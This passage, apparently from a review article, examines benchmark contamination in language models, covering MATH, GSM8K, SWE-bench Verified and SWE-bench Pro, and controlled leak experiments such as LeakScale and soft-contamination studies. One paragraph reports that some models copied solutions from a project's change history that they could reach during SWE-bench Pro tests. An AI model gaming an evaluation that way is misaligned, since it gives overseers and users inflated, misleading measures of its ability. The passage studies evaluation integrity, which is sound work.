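This may explain the CoDeC results in *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026). On MATH, the larger collection that MATH-500 comes from, Qwen3-4B scored 45.9% and Llama 3.2 3B scored 51.2%. Pythia-1.4B, whose training data predates the benchmark, scored 14.9%. Llama scored higher than Qwen, although Llama 3.1 could complete very few MATH-500 problems. The two tests used different versions of the models, but the contrast suggests that CoDeC may be detecting training on similar mathematics.

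### Changing the meaning

Senatorov and colleagues redefined the arithmetic operations in problems from GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. If *a* + *b* now means 2*a* + *b*, for instance, then 3 + 4 is 10. The story and the order of the steps stay the same, but the published answer is no longer correct.

The weakness is that unfamiliar arithmetic is harder, so a lower score doesn't prove that the model had been relying on memory. (The same kind of recall can occur in software, where a model may remember a published repair.)

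### Silent computation or recall

A quick answer to a maths problem could come from memory or from silent computation, which the model carries out in its layers without writing anything down. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*. They tested three reasoning models built on Qwen2.5 on 250 GSM8K problems in 11 languages. To prevent written reasoning, they gave each model an empty reasoning section and made it state a number straight away. The models got about a fifth of these quick answers right in languages such as English, French and Chinese.

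They then took the problems that a model had solved at least once in ten quick attempts, and either changed one number or paraphrased the text. A model that computes its answers should stop giving the old answer when a number changes, but keep giving it when the text is only paraphrased. The table gives the results in English, again counting a match if it appeared in any of ten attempts.

| Model size (billion weights) | Old answer after number change, quick (%) | Same, with written reasoning (%) | Right answer after paraphrase, quick (%) | Same, with written reasoning (%) |
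|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 31 | 25 | 70 | 100 |
| 14 | 27 | 16 | 86 | 100 |
| 32 | 32 | 20 | 81 | 99 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised some answers but computed most. The models seldom gave the old answer after a problem's numbers were changed, which supports this conclusion. Even that low rate overstates recall, because about 10% of the changes left the correct answer the same. In Swahili, the models gave the old answer more often, 37 to 52% of the time. They were also weaker at solving Swahili problems without reasoning, so they may have relied more on memory there.

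But the number test only counted how often the model repeated the old answer. A model that gave a different wrong answer would also have passed, so the test is better at ruling out recall than at showing that the model solved the changed problem. Also counting correct answers to the changed problems would make the test stronger.

The paraphrase results are also hard to interpret because a problem entered the test if the model had solved it once in ten attempts, which could be luck. If the model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, it has only a 65% chance of solving the problem at least once in ten new attempts, even with the original wording. Some of the apparent loss from paraphrasing may therefore have nothing to do with the wording.

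Silent computation also had limits. On translated AIME problems, the models rarely reached the right answer before writing it in their reasoning, so a quick correct answer to a problem that hard is more likely to come from recall.

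## SWE-bench Verified: recalling a repair before seeing the code

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects, including Django, a framework for building websites. Each problem began as an issue, which is a bug report or feature request posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. A model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue.

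Programmers on these projects have already fixed each issue. Their repair is the reference answer, and the model's repair is graded with the tests that accompanied the reference. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct repair, while others check that the rest of the program still works. The model never sees the tests, and its repair can differ completely from the reference as long as it passes them all.

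Models usually attempt these tasks as agents, opening files, running commands and editing code over many steps, so the finished repair is not a quick answer. But the issues, repairs and tests are all public and may have been in a model's training data. A model that can write a repair before seeing any of the code has either inferred it from the issue or recalled it.

### OpenAI's audit

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older collection, SWE-bench, and removed those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models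 or from flaws in the benchmark.

Engineers examined 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was a test that required a detail missing from the issue. In one task, for example, the tests require a function named `get_annotation`, so a model that writes a working function under any other name fails.

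The faulty tasks number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives an earlier estimate of 5 to 10% in *SWE-bench Verified*, its description of the benchmark. If none of the 82 could be passed from the issue and the old code alone, a model should need outside knowledge or lucky guesses to score above about 84%.

GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One was to add a way to stop certain Django web forms from creating new records. The tests required a new parameter called `edit_only`, a name the issue didn't specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had a parameter of that name, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and inferred that the code it had been given might be older. Django did add the parameter in version 4.1. OpenAI gives this detail for only one of the 31 tasks, so the model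 may have passed some of the others by guessing what the tests required.

### Fifteen turns of questioning

To look for leaks more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. OpenAI chose models that don't reason at length before replying, so what they recalled was close to a quick answer. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per task and could adjust its instructions, its questions and the opening words of the other model's reply based on what had worked so far. After each turn, a judge model rated how much task-specific information the reply contained that the prompt had not supplied.

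In one case GPT-5 proposed a "memory game" and gave GPT-5.2 the task's ID and part of the issue's title. The issue was that Django queried its database even when the username was missing. GPT-5.2 named the right file and function and produced the key line of the repair, `if username is None or password is None`, followed by code to stop the function.

OpenAI describes this as the exact reference repair, but GPT-5.2 put the line in the wrong place. The function first checks whether the username was passed under another label, such as an email address, and the reference repair comes after that check. GPT-5.2 put its line before the check, where it would reject users who log in that way. The model reproduced the wording of the repair without accounting for its effect in that position.

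GPT-5 could see the reference repair and could have steered the other model towards the answer. OpenAI therefore had another judge model check every strong case for hints that gave away too much, and staff reviewed the published examples by hand. In the username case, the hint didn't mention the password, but a good programmer might have thought to check for it anyway.

Gemini's published example is harder to explain by hints in the prompt. GPT-5 generated the prompt, which was for a description of the task and its repair. The only information it gave about the task was the label "django__django-11099", which consists of the project's name and a number. Gemini's response described a flaw that let usernames end in a line break, and reproduced the small change that fixed it in two places, with the correct line numbers.

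Claude's example is more ambiguous. It quoted word for word a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library. The reference repair deleted exactly those lines, so they were in Astropy's public code before the repair. GPT-5's question also disclosed what the repair was meant to stop. Claude had memorised part of the file, but the quotation alone doesn't show that it had seen the repair.

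These examples show that some tasks leaked, as the MATH-500 completions do for mathematics, but not how many. OpenAI didn't publish the number of strong cases per model, and Ganhotra (2026) criticises the company in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* for withholding its verdicts on individual tasks. Outsiders therefore can't check whether models score higher on the tasks they can recall.

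### When useful knowledge is an unfair advantage

A programmer who maintains a Django website needs to know that version 4.1 has an `edit_only` parameter, so a model that recalls the name at once is more useful. In this task, though, Django's release notes reveal a requirement that the tests enforce but the issue omits. A programmer working on the issue when it was new could not have read those notes, because they announce the result of that work.

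Stored knowledge can therefore be robust and still contaminate a test. GPT-5.2 might pass every perturbation test by describing `edit_only` correctly however the question is worded and telling it apart from similar parameters. Its success on this task would still be weak evidence of how well it would handle an issue that nobody has solved yet.

A score that mixes memory with problem-solving will probably mislead a company with private code more than one that builds ordinary Django websites. Much of what the model remembers about Django will be useful for building those websites, but it won't help with the private code, since the training data contained no release notes for that code.

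The faulty test also made the leak matter more. If the test had accepted any sensible parameter name, a model with no memory of the release notes could have passed too.

### Disguising the code

If memory of a project helps a model, changing the project's appearance should make the model perform worse. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on SWE-bench Verified in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. A repository is a project's collection of code files, and the title alludes to Schrödinger's cat because each repository takes on its final form only when a model starts work on it.

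They first looked for leaks using human experts in the role that OpenAI had given to GPT-5. The experts split each issue into small pieces of information and revealed them round by round, starting with the vaguest, to a model that could not see the code. After each round, the experts judged whether the model had given any details specific to the task that they had not yet told it. They recorded whether it had named an affected file or function, described the logic of the repair, or reproduced actual lines of the repair or its tests.

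Every model showed evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled lines of the repair or details of the tests on more than 18%. The lower figure is more convincing because a model that knows Django well can often guess which file handles usernames, and each new piece of the issue makes guessing easier. A comparison with issues too new for the models to have seen would have shown how often such guesses succeed.

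For the main experiment, Chen and colleagues disguised the repositories in four ways without changing what the programs did. They reworded the issue and renamed the project's files, functions and other components, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reordered functions and classes within files and rewrote the code around the bug in an equivalent form. After reordering or rewriting code, they ran the tests to confirm that the bug remained and nothing else had broken. Reviewers also compared 100 tasks for each kind of change with the originals.

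The table gives the share of tasks each model solved on its first attempt.

| Model | Original (%) | Fully disguised (%) | Drop from renaming alone (points) | Increase in actions, fully disguised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 36.2 | 7.4 | 62 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 35.6 | 6.4 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 | 6.0 | 116 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7 | 42.3 | – | 81 |

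Success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Gemini had the largest drop, but its test used only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage. Renaming caused most of the decline. Rewording the issue made no difference to the two GPT models and lowered DeepSeek's success rate by 2.0 points, so a test that changed only the wording would have missed nearly all of the effect.

An action here is one step by the agent, such as a search or an edit. In the two models that the researchers analyzed in detail, more than 80% of the extra actions went toward finding and understanding the relevant code. On one Django issue, an agent submitted the same repair with the original names and with the disguised ones, but it took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the disguised ones, because it could no longer go straight to the right file.

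### Does the disguise just make the task harder?

Good names help even a reader who has never seen the project. "Query" suggests a request to a database, and "Ledger" suggests accounts. A programmer with no memory of Django might therefore also struggle more with the disguised version.

Chen and colleagues checked this with 110 issues posted after GPT-5.4-mini came out. The model solved 17.27% of them with the original code and the same share with the disguised code. It took 8% more actions on the disguised code, compared with 76% more on SWE-bench Verified. If the disguise made every task much harder, the model's performance on these issues should have dropped too.

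However, the control covers only one model, and its 17.27% success rate on 110 tasks means it solved only 19. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini solved about a quarter fewer tasks with the disguise. The same proportional drop on the newer issues would be four or five tasks, which chance could hide. The newer issues were also much harder for the model, and those it solved may have been ones where names mattered little, for instance because the issue described the faulty code clearly.

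The difference in extra actions is large enough to take more seriously. It suggests that the models rely on familiarity with the public versions of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, but it doesn't show whether they remember particular repairs or just know projects such as Django well. On the newer issues, the extra effort was also greater in long-established, widely used projects, even though the model could not have seen those repairs in training. That looks like general knowledge of a project, which most users would want a model to have.

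### Naming the faulty file from the issue alone

An earlier study, *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025), tried to separate knowledge of a project from memory of particular issues. It gave ten models only the name of a project and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed changing. The models could write a short discussion before answering, but saw no code and no list of files.

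The researchers used four sets of issues in this comparison: SWE-bench Verified, other tasks from the original SWE-bench, a set of mostly newer issues from the same 12 projects, and issues from other popular Python projects. The table shows the results for o3, the most accurate model. The last column leaves out issues whose text contained a file path or a line of code that would reveal a path.

| Issues | Right file (%) | Right file, no path given away (%) |
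|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76 | 70 |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69 | 63 |
| Newer issues, same projects | 59 | 50 |
| Other popular projects | 55 | 47 |

Knowing the projects can't by itself explain the 17-point gap between SWE-bench Verified and the newer issues, because both come from the same projects. Some of the gap may arise because engineers chose the Verified tasks partly for their clear descriptions. But the other SWE-bench tasks weren't chosen for clarity, and o3 still did 10 points better on them than on the newer issues. It could have remembered individual issues, or its knowledge of the projects' layout could have been out of date for the newer issues because projects reorganise their files over time.

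Liang and colleagues also deleted the functions that a repair had changed and asked models to write them again from the issue and the rest of the file. They measured what share of the five-token runs in the result matched the reference. Claude 4 Opus matched 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on the newer issues and 13.9% on other projects. Exact wording is harder to infer than a file's location, so this is better evidence that the model had seen the repaired code.

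In a simpler test, eight models received the lines just before each change and continued from there. They reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 12 to 32% of the tasks. However, some changes are a single predictable line, and the test had no comparison with newer issues. All of these models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence of how much current models have memorized.

### How much the leaks raise scores

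A model that has seen a repair may not use it. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect on scores by removing the tasks a model had probably seen and recalculating its results. They first checked whether the model could complete unusual snippets from a project more often than expected for a model that hadn't trained on it. They then checked whether the repair was still in the project's code when the model's training data ended, and if so, counted the task as seen. The two steps worked well on three open models with known training data, with an AUROC of about 0.9.

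Removing these tasks lowered the success rates of the ten best submissions to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, as of October 2025, by 5 to 12% of their original values. The top submission solved 394 of all 500 tasks (78.8%) and 130 of the 174 that remained (74.7%). On tasks that would take a programmer one to four hours, the rates fell by 20% or more, but at most 25 such tasks remained, so those figures are rough. The overall drop was 42.5% for the leading 2023 model and 5.2% for the leading 2025 one.

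The comparison kept tasks whose repairs had later disappeared from the project's code. Code that programmers soon rewrite may be harder to fix, which would exaggerate the effect of the leaks. But the original repairs remain visible on GitHub, so a model may have seen some of the remaining tasks too, which would understate it.

The researchers also found 30 tasks that all ten submissions failed, although the models had probably seen the repair. In 16 of these tasks, the agents changed the wrong part of the code. As with trivia questions, a model can have the answer in its weights and still fail to retrieve it or apply it in the right place.

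Anthropic did its own filtering, removing SWE-bench tasks that Claude Mythos Preview might have memorised. According to *Section 6*, a summary of part of the company's published report on the model, the model's gains held up however strict the filter was. No such filter can be complete. Wu, He and colleagues point out that a model can remember the idea behind a repair and write it differently, or work out a repair that happens to match the reference.

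These estimates suggest that leaks gave recent models a modest overall advantage on the benchmark, and that most of their success did not depend on having seen the repair. This is compatible with OpenAI's decision to drop the benchmark, because even a modest advantage can decide which model ranks first when the leaders are only a point or two apart.

### Leaked tests and faulty tests

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers report results on another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. OpenAI had also found some leaks when it questioned models about that benchmark, but they were rarer and less complete, and no model reproduced a whole reference repair.

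Five months later, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after auditing the 731 public tasks. An automated check flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken. In a parallel review, software engineers, five to each task, judged 249 to be broken. Those counts are 27% and 34% of the benchmark, and OpenAI's rounded estimate is about 30%.

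This was mostly a different problem from leakage. A leaked test favors models that saw the questions or answers in training, but it can still measure other models fairly. A faulty test misgrades answers whether or not a model has seen it. Replacing the questions can fix a leak, but new questions written the same way will have the same faults.

Faults in a benchmark can also raise or lower scores. Some tests in SWE-bench Pro were too strict, and some task descriptions left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour, so models that had done good work failed. Other tests checked too little and let incomplete repairs pass. The best score had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which would have been impossible if all the broken tasks had been unsolvable. Lenient tests explain some of the passes on broken tasks. In other cases, models may have guessed an unstated requirement from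 the surrounding code, or remembered it, as GPT-5.2 did with `edit_only`.

SWE-bench Pro also has leaks. Ganhotra notes that when OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it attached a warning about memorisation to the model's score on the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models had copied solutions from the project's record of past changes, which they could access during the test. This leak comes from the test environment and involves no stored knowledge. Epoch AI prevents it on SWE-bench Verified by deleting the record of later changes and cutting off network access. Answers can also leak through the question. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) found solutions written out in the issues or the comments below them.

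Newer benchmarks try to grade more fairly. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, judges whether a change is good enough to accept, using criteria that open-source maintainers helped develop. Such criteria can reduce the number of faulty tests, but a well-graded task can still leak.

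## Leaking test questions on purpose: what exposure does to scores

Reciting a leaked test question doesn't show how many points the leak added to a model's score, because the model might have answered correctly anyway. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes such recitation by ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a base model from Baidu. After answering a problem from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the model went on to write out other problems from the set that were not in its prompt. It reproduced 96% of them with their reference solutions, in one case including a typo.

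The researchers then recalculated ERNIE's scores with every recited question marked wrong. Its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and its HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.7%. This assumes that ERNIE would have failed every question it recited, but it could probably have solved many of them unaided, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, which recited far fewer questions, still averaged 76.5 after the same recalculation. The method can also miss part of the effect, because a leak may help with questions that a model can't recite.

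To measure how exposure changes scores, researchers need two models that differ only in whether they saw the question. Outsiders can't train such a pair of commercial models, so researchers train their own models and leak questions into the training data.

### Memorising an answer and using it

Magar and Schwartz (2022) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Data Contamination*. They trained BERT, an older type of model that fills in blanks, on Wikipedia mixed with test items and their labels, such as a film review and its rating, but kept some of the test items out. They then hid the labels and measured memorisation as the difference in how often the model filled in the right one for items it had seen and items it hadn't. After fine-tuning the model on the task in the usual way, they measured exploitation, which is what the leak adds to the score, as the difference in accuracy between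 the two groups.

With 200 copies of each review among 60 million tokens of Wikipedia, memorisation reached 60 percentage points and exploitation almost 40. With 100 copies among 600 million tokens, memorisation was still 15 points, but exploitation was below 1. When the leak came early in training, exploitation reached 17 points, more than memorisation. A test that only checks what a model can recite could therefore flag a leak that barely affects scores or miss one that raises them. These models were tiny by current standards, but later experiments on larger models also found leaks that had little visible effect at first and raised scores later.

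### LeakScale: questions that only a leak can answer

On most benchmarks, a model can get a question right through ability, memory or both. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) rules out ability by using invented tasks whose answers can't be worked out. Each task is a database query or a short Python function with a value missing, along with a code and four options. For example, a function might select the records whose value is at least some number, and the options might be 3, 5, 7 and 9. A private list assigns the correct option to each code, and nothing in the task hints at which it is. To check an answer, a program inserts the model's choice and runs the completed query or function on hidden data. Singh kept only tasks where one option always gave the right output and each of the others failed at least a quarter of the time.

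There were 2,048 tasks, half in the database language SQL and half in Python. Singh divided each half into two groups and trained two adapters per model and language. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. One adapter learned the answers to the first group and the other learned the answers to the second, with matched amounts of other training material. Every task therefore has a score from an adapter that saw its answer and a score from one that didn't. The estimated effect is the average difference over all *N* tasks:

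$$\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{f}\left(y_f^{\text{exposed}} - y_f^{\text{unexposed}}\right)$$

Here *y* is the share of 16 attempts at task *f* that were right. Because each task is compared with itself, a difference in scores can't be due to the leaked tasks being easier than the others.

Each leaked answer appeared in 64 training examples, half with the full task and half with only the code and the options. Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B then gave quick answers to the original tasks, reworded versions, and versions with renamed tables, columns or data fields. Without exposure, they scored about 25% on every version, as expected from guessing.

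| Model and language | Gain, original task (points) | Gain, reworded (points) | Gain, renamed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

All the gains were too large to be chance variation between tasks, although Singh trained each adapter only once, so they could differ in another training run. A simple formula helps to interpret them. If a model would get a share *a* of the questions right without a leak, and it recalls a share *r* of the leaked answers whether or not it needs them, then

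$$\text{gain} = r(1 - a)$$

In LeakScale, *a* is 0.25, so the gains on the original tasks correspond to recalling 4 to 14% of the answers. That is low after 64 exposures. One likely reason is that Singh ran the adapters at only 28 to 44% of full strength, so the size of the gains depends on this setting as well as on the leak.

Dividing each gain by 64 gives 0.05 to 0.17 points per exposure, but this average is a poor guide to the effect of a single exposure, because LeakScale used one amount of exposure throughout and the first copy of an answer could matter much more than the last. LeakScale also can't show which form of leak is more harmful, because the models were always exposed to both. Model size had no consistent effect. Gemma has over four times as many weights as Mistral, but on the original tasks it gained more in SQL and less in Python. The two models also differ in other ways.

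The gains remained when the questions were reworded, which Singh takes as evidence that a leak's effect doesn't depend on the exact text. But every version kept the same code, which most benchmark questions don't have, and a model that has linked the code to its answer can answer correctly without using the rest of the question.

### More copies and larger models

Two other studies varied the number of copies. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained models from scratch and scattered questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks through the training text. Training used about 20 tokens per model weight, a ratio named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model. The table shows accuracy on questions that appeared 0, 4, 12 or 144 times in the training text.

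| Model size (million weights) | Never seen (%) | 4 copies (%) | 12 copies (%) | 144 copies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1,600 | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four copies added about 6 points for the smallest model and 16 for the largest, so larger models gained more from the same leak. Additional copies also had less effect. In the largest model, the first four copies added nearly 4 points each, and the next eight added less than 2 each.

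Leaked written solutions affect scores differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models with 34 to 344 million weights on text containing up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set with its solutions. Up to 10 copies made almost no difference to the share of problems solved, but scores rose sharply at around 100 copies. Larger models again benefited more.

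The length of the answer probably explains much of the contrast. On a multiple-choice question, a model only has to rank the right option above a few others. To recite a solution, it has to get a long run of tokens right. If it has a 99% chance of getting each one right, it will complete about 37% of 100-token solutions but only 2% of 400-token ones. Schaeffer and colleagues found that longer solutions were harder to recall, especially when the sampling setting made less probable tokens more likely to be chosen. A leak may therefore need fewer copies to affect a quick answer than a full solution, though the two studies used different models and tests.

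When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed their numbers, accuracy fell to almost zero, the same as without a leak. These models were far too small to solve competition mathematics, so they could only answer from memory. A larger model might learn something useful from the same solutions.

### Leaks that fade and come back

A leak early in training can lose its effect by the end. Bordt and colleagues showed their smallest model some questions up to 144 times in one stretch of training, then continued with new text. After about 100 further tokens per weight, the model did no better on the leaked questions than on others. The effect faded less when the later training kept repeating the same text, so new text seems to help erase it.

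They also leaked four copies of four benchmarks to a partly trained version of OLMo-7B. Its accuracy rose by an average of 17 points, but 87% of that gain disappeared after another 13% of the remaining training. Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. A change made to the weights at step *t*₁ has, by step *t*₂, shrunk to a fraction

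$$w = \prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2}(1 - \gamma_i\lambda)$$

of its original size, where *γ* is the size of the training steps and *λ* is the decay setting. With *γ* at 0.0003 and *λ* at 0.1, for example, about 5% remains after 100,000 steps. In the small model, forgetting was even faster than this. Bordt and colleagues used the formula to estimate that Llama 3 405B had forgotten the first 10% of its training data. They couldn't test this directly, and an early change can still influence a model by steering its later training.

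The forgetting experiments leaked the questions in one burst, which favours forgetting. Models remembered the questions best when Bordt and colleagues spread the copies evenly through training. A popular benchmark probably appears on many websites, and so throughout the training data.

More recent work suggests that a model can also appear to have forgotten a leak when it hasn't. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) took four models with 0.5 to 4 billion weights and trained them on another 25 billion tokens. In one version, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the test questions from GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, and MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks. Scores rose after the leak, but by the end of this training they had returned to about the level of the version without the leak.

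They then trained both versions further on clean examples of the same tasks. The version that had seen the test questions pulled ahead again, by more than 2 percentage points in nearly every comparison and by up to 4. Developers almost always train a model this way before releasing it, so a check on the base model could miss a leak that affects the finished product. The gaps are small, though, and the reported error margins don't include differences between training runs.

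After fine-tuning on worked examples, models that had seen the leaked questions had an advantage only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, they also did somewhat better on two related tests, which Kocyigit and Yildirim take as a sign of useful learning. But one of these, GSM-Plus, consists of edited GSM8K problems, so remembering the originals could have helped.

### Test questions in other words

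Developers usually look for leaks by searching training data for long runs of words that match a test. This search misses questions that ask for the same thing in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call such leaks "soft contamination". They count a training example as a near-equivalent if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. One MBPP task, for instance, is to flatten a list that contains other lists. The training data of Olmo 3, a newer open model, included a differently written function that does this.

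They searched a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all the data from its later training for near-equivalents of test items. A program turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picked out the closest matches to each item. Gemini 3 Flash checked whether the matches were near-equivalents, and a stronger Gemini model rechecked the ones it flagged. The search found at least one near-equivalent for every MBPP problem and for 76% of problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. No single standard filtering method would have removed more than 6.5% of the near-equivalents.

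The MBPP result is less surprising than it sounds, since many introductions to programming explain how to flatten a list. Spiesberger and colleagues call the Codeforces figure a lower bound because the judge missed some near-equivalents, but the judge also accepted some false matches, so the figure could also be too high. Each problem had at least 100 candidate matches. If the judge wrongly accepted 1% of them, and its errors were independent, it would flag 63% of problems that had no near-equivalent.

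They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies or near-equivalents of half of a benchmark, then tested it on both halves. The training answers included reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows the results for MBPP and for MuSR, a set of long stories, such as murder mysteries, that a reader has to reason through. The last column gives the score on a related test, HumanEval for MBPP and TrueDetective for MuSR.

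| Benchmark and training | Seen half (%) | Unseen half (%) | Related test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no fine-tuning | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, least similar near-equivalents | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| MBPP, no fine-tuning | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP, near-equivalents | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by more than 20 points on both the seen and unseen halves, even when the model trained on exact copies, so memory of particular stories can't explain the gain. Training on texts that were only similar barely helped. On MBPP, exact copies mostly helped with the tasks the model had seen, which looks like memorisation, while near-equivalents helped about equally with both halves. On ZebraLogic, near-equivalents barely helped, and one version lowered the scores.

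In a more realistic test, near-equivalents made up 5% of a larger set of fine-tuning data. Three models trained on this set scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR items than they did when trained on clean data. The researchers chose the amount by estimating that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are near-equivalents of any given MBPP task. But that rate comes from common programming exercises, and the researchers had found no near-equivalents of MuSR items in Olmo's data. The experiment therefore shows that such a leak could raise MuSR scores, but it doesn't measure how much real leaks have raised them.

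### Contamination or learning?

The gain on the unseen half of MuSR is learning, just as a student who does better on new exam questions after working through old ones has learned something. It is useful to someone who wants a model to solve MuSR-style mysteries. But it misleads people who read the score as a measure of general reasoning, because a model that has practised one kind of puzzle will look better than an equally able model that hasn't.

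Spiesberger and colleagues argue that the learning is "shallow", meaning that it carries over to new items from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The evidence for this is weak. The score on TrueDetective didn't change, but it was barely above the 24% expected from guessing, so the test may have been too hard to show any improvement. On the programming tasks, where the related test was not too hard for the model, its score rose by almost 12 points, which looks like a real improvement in writing Python.

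The experiments suggest that if a gain appears only on the leaked questions, the model has memorised them. If the gain extends to new questions of the same kind, the score is a fair guide to that kind of question but may still exaggerate wider ability. Checking for that exaggeration requires a related test that the model can partly solve. LeakScale's gains appear only on the leaked questions because its answers are arbitrary, like strangers' birthdays, so learning one doesn't help the model answer another.

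### New questions matched to old ones

Researchers can't retrain a commercial model without the leak, but they can write a new test of the same difficulty. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They hired people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems, without help from a language model. They matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to those in GSM8K.

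Three checks make it unlikely that harder questions explain a large drop in score from GSM8K to GSM1k. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 22% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems. Two older models, whose training data predates GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets.

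The models with the largest drops scored about 8 percentage points lower on the new set. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on it, while the GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Even models with large drops could solve new problems. Microsoft's small Phi-2 scored 6 points lower but still got more than half of them right.

Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why the leading models did well. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been able to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. They favour the second reason, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company probably didn't clean the data for just that one. The gain formula supports this. If a model recalls half of the leaked answers, the leak adds 30 points if the model could already solve 40%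 of the questions, but only 2.5 points if it could solve 95%. A small gap in a strong model is therefore weak evidence that nothing leaked.

The gaps also had other causes. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger gaps, but with many exceptions. The Llemma models showed almost no gap, even though their training data contained a few GSM8K problems. Developers may have trained on similar problems, or chosen which version of a model to release by its GSM8K score.

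### How much of the concern is justified

There is a good case that people often overstate the effect of contamination. Finding a test question in the training data proves little, because a model may have seen it only once, long before the end of training, and forgotten it since. Many models train on far more text per weight than the ones in Bordt's table, which gives them more time to forget. On the AA-Omniscience benchmark, models scored almost the same on public and private questions.

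A sudden rise in scores isn't proof of a leak either, because clean training can raise them even more. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on data that included three copies of six benchmarks raised its average score by 10.8 points more than fine-tuning on a similar amount of clean data. Training on 1.2 million clean examples raised the average by almost 19 points, though this required far more computation.

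This case is weaker for leaks late in training, when little new text follows. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of about half of the ZebraLogic test in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, one of its last training stages. The developers have since fixed this. Averages can also hide large differences between models. ERNIE's average was the highest of the four base models in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, but the lowest once the researchers marked the recited questions wrong.

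The same study has the closest recent counterpart to GSM1k. It tested two models from 2026 on 89 programming tasks and on modified versions from MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or the starting code. On the modified versions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops of 13 and 16 points are larger than any in GSM1k, but the comparison is less controlled because the modified tasks may be harder. The study didn't test people, or models too old to have seen the originals, which would have ruled this out.

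## Asking the model whether it knows, and giving it time to think

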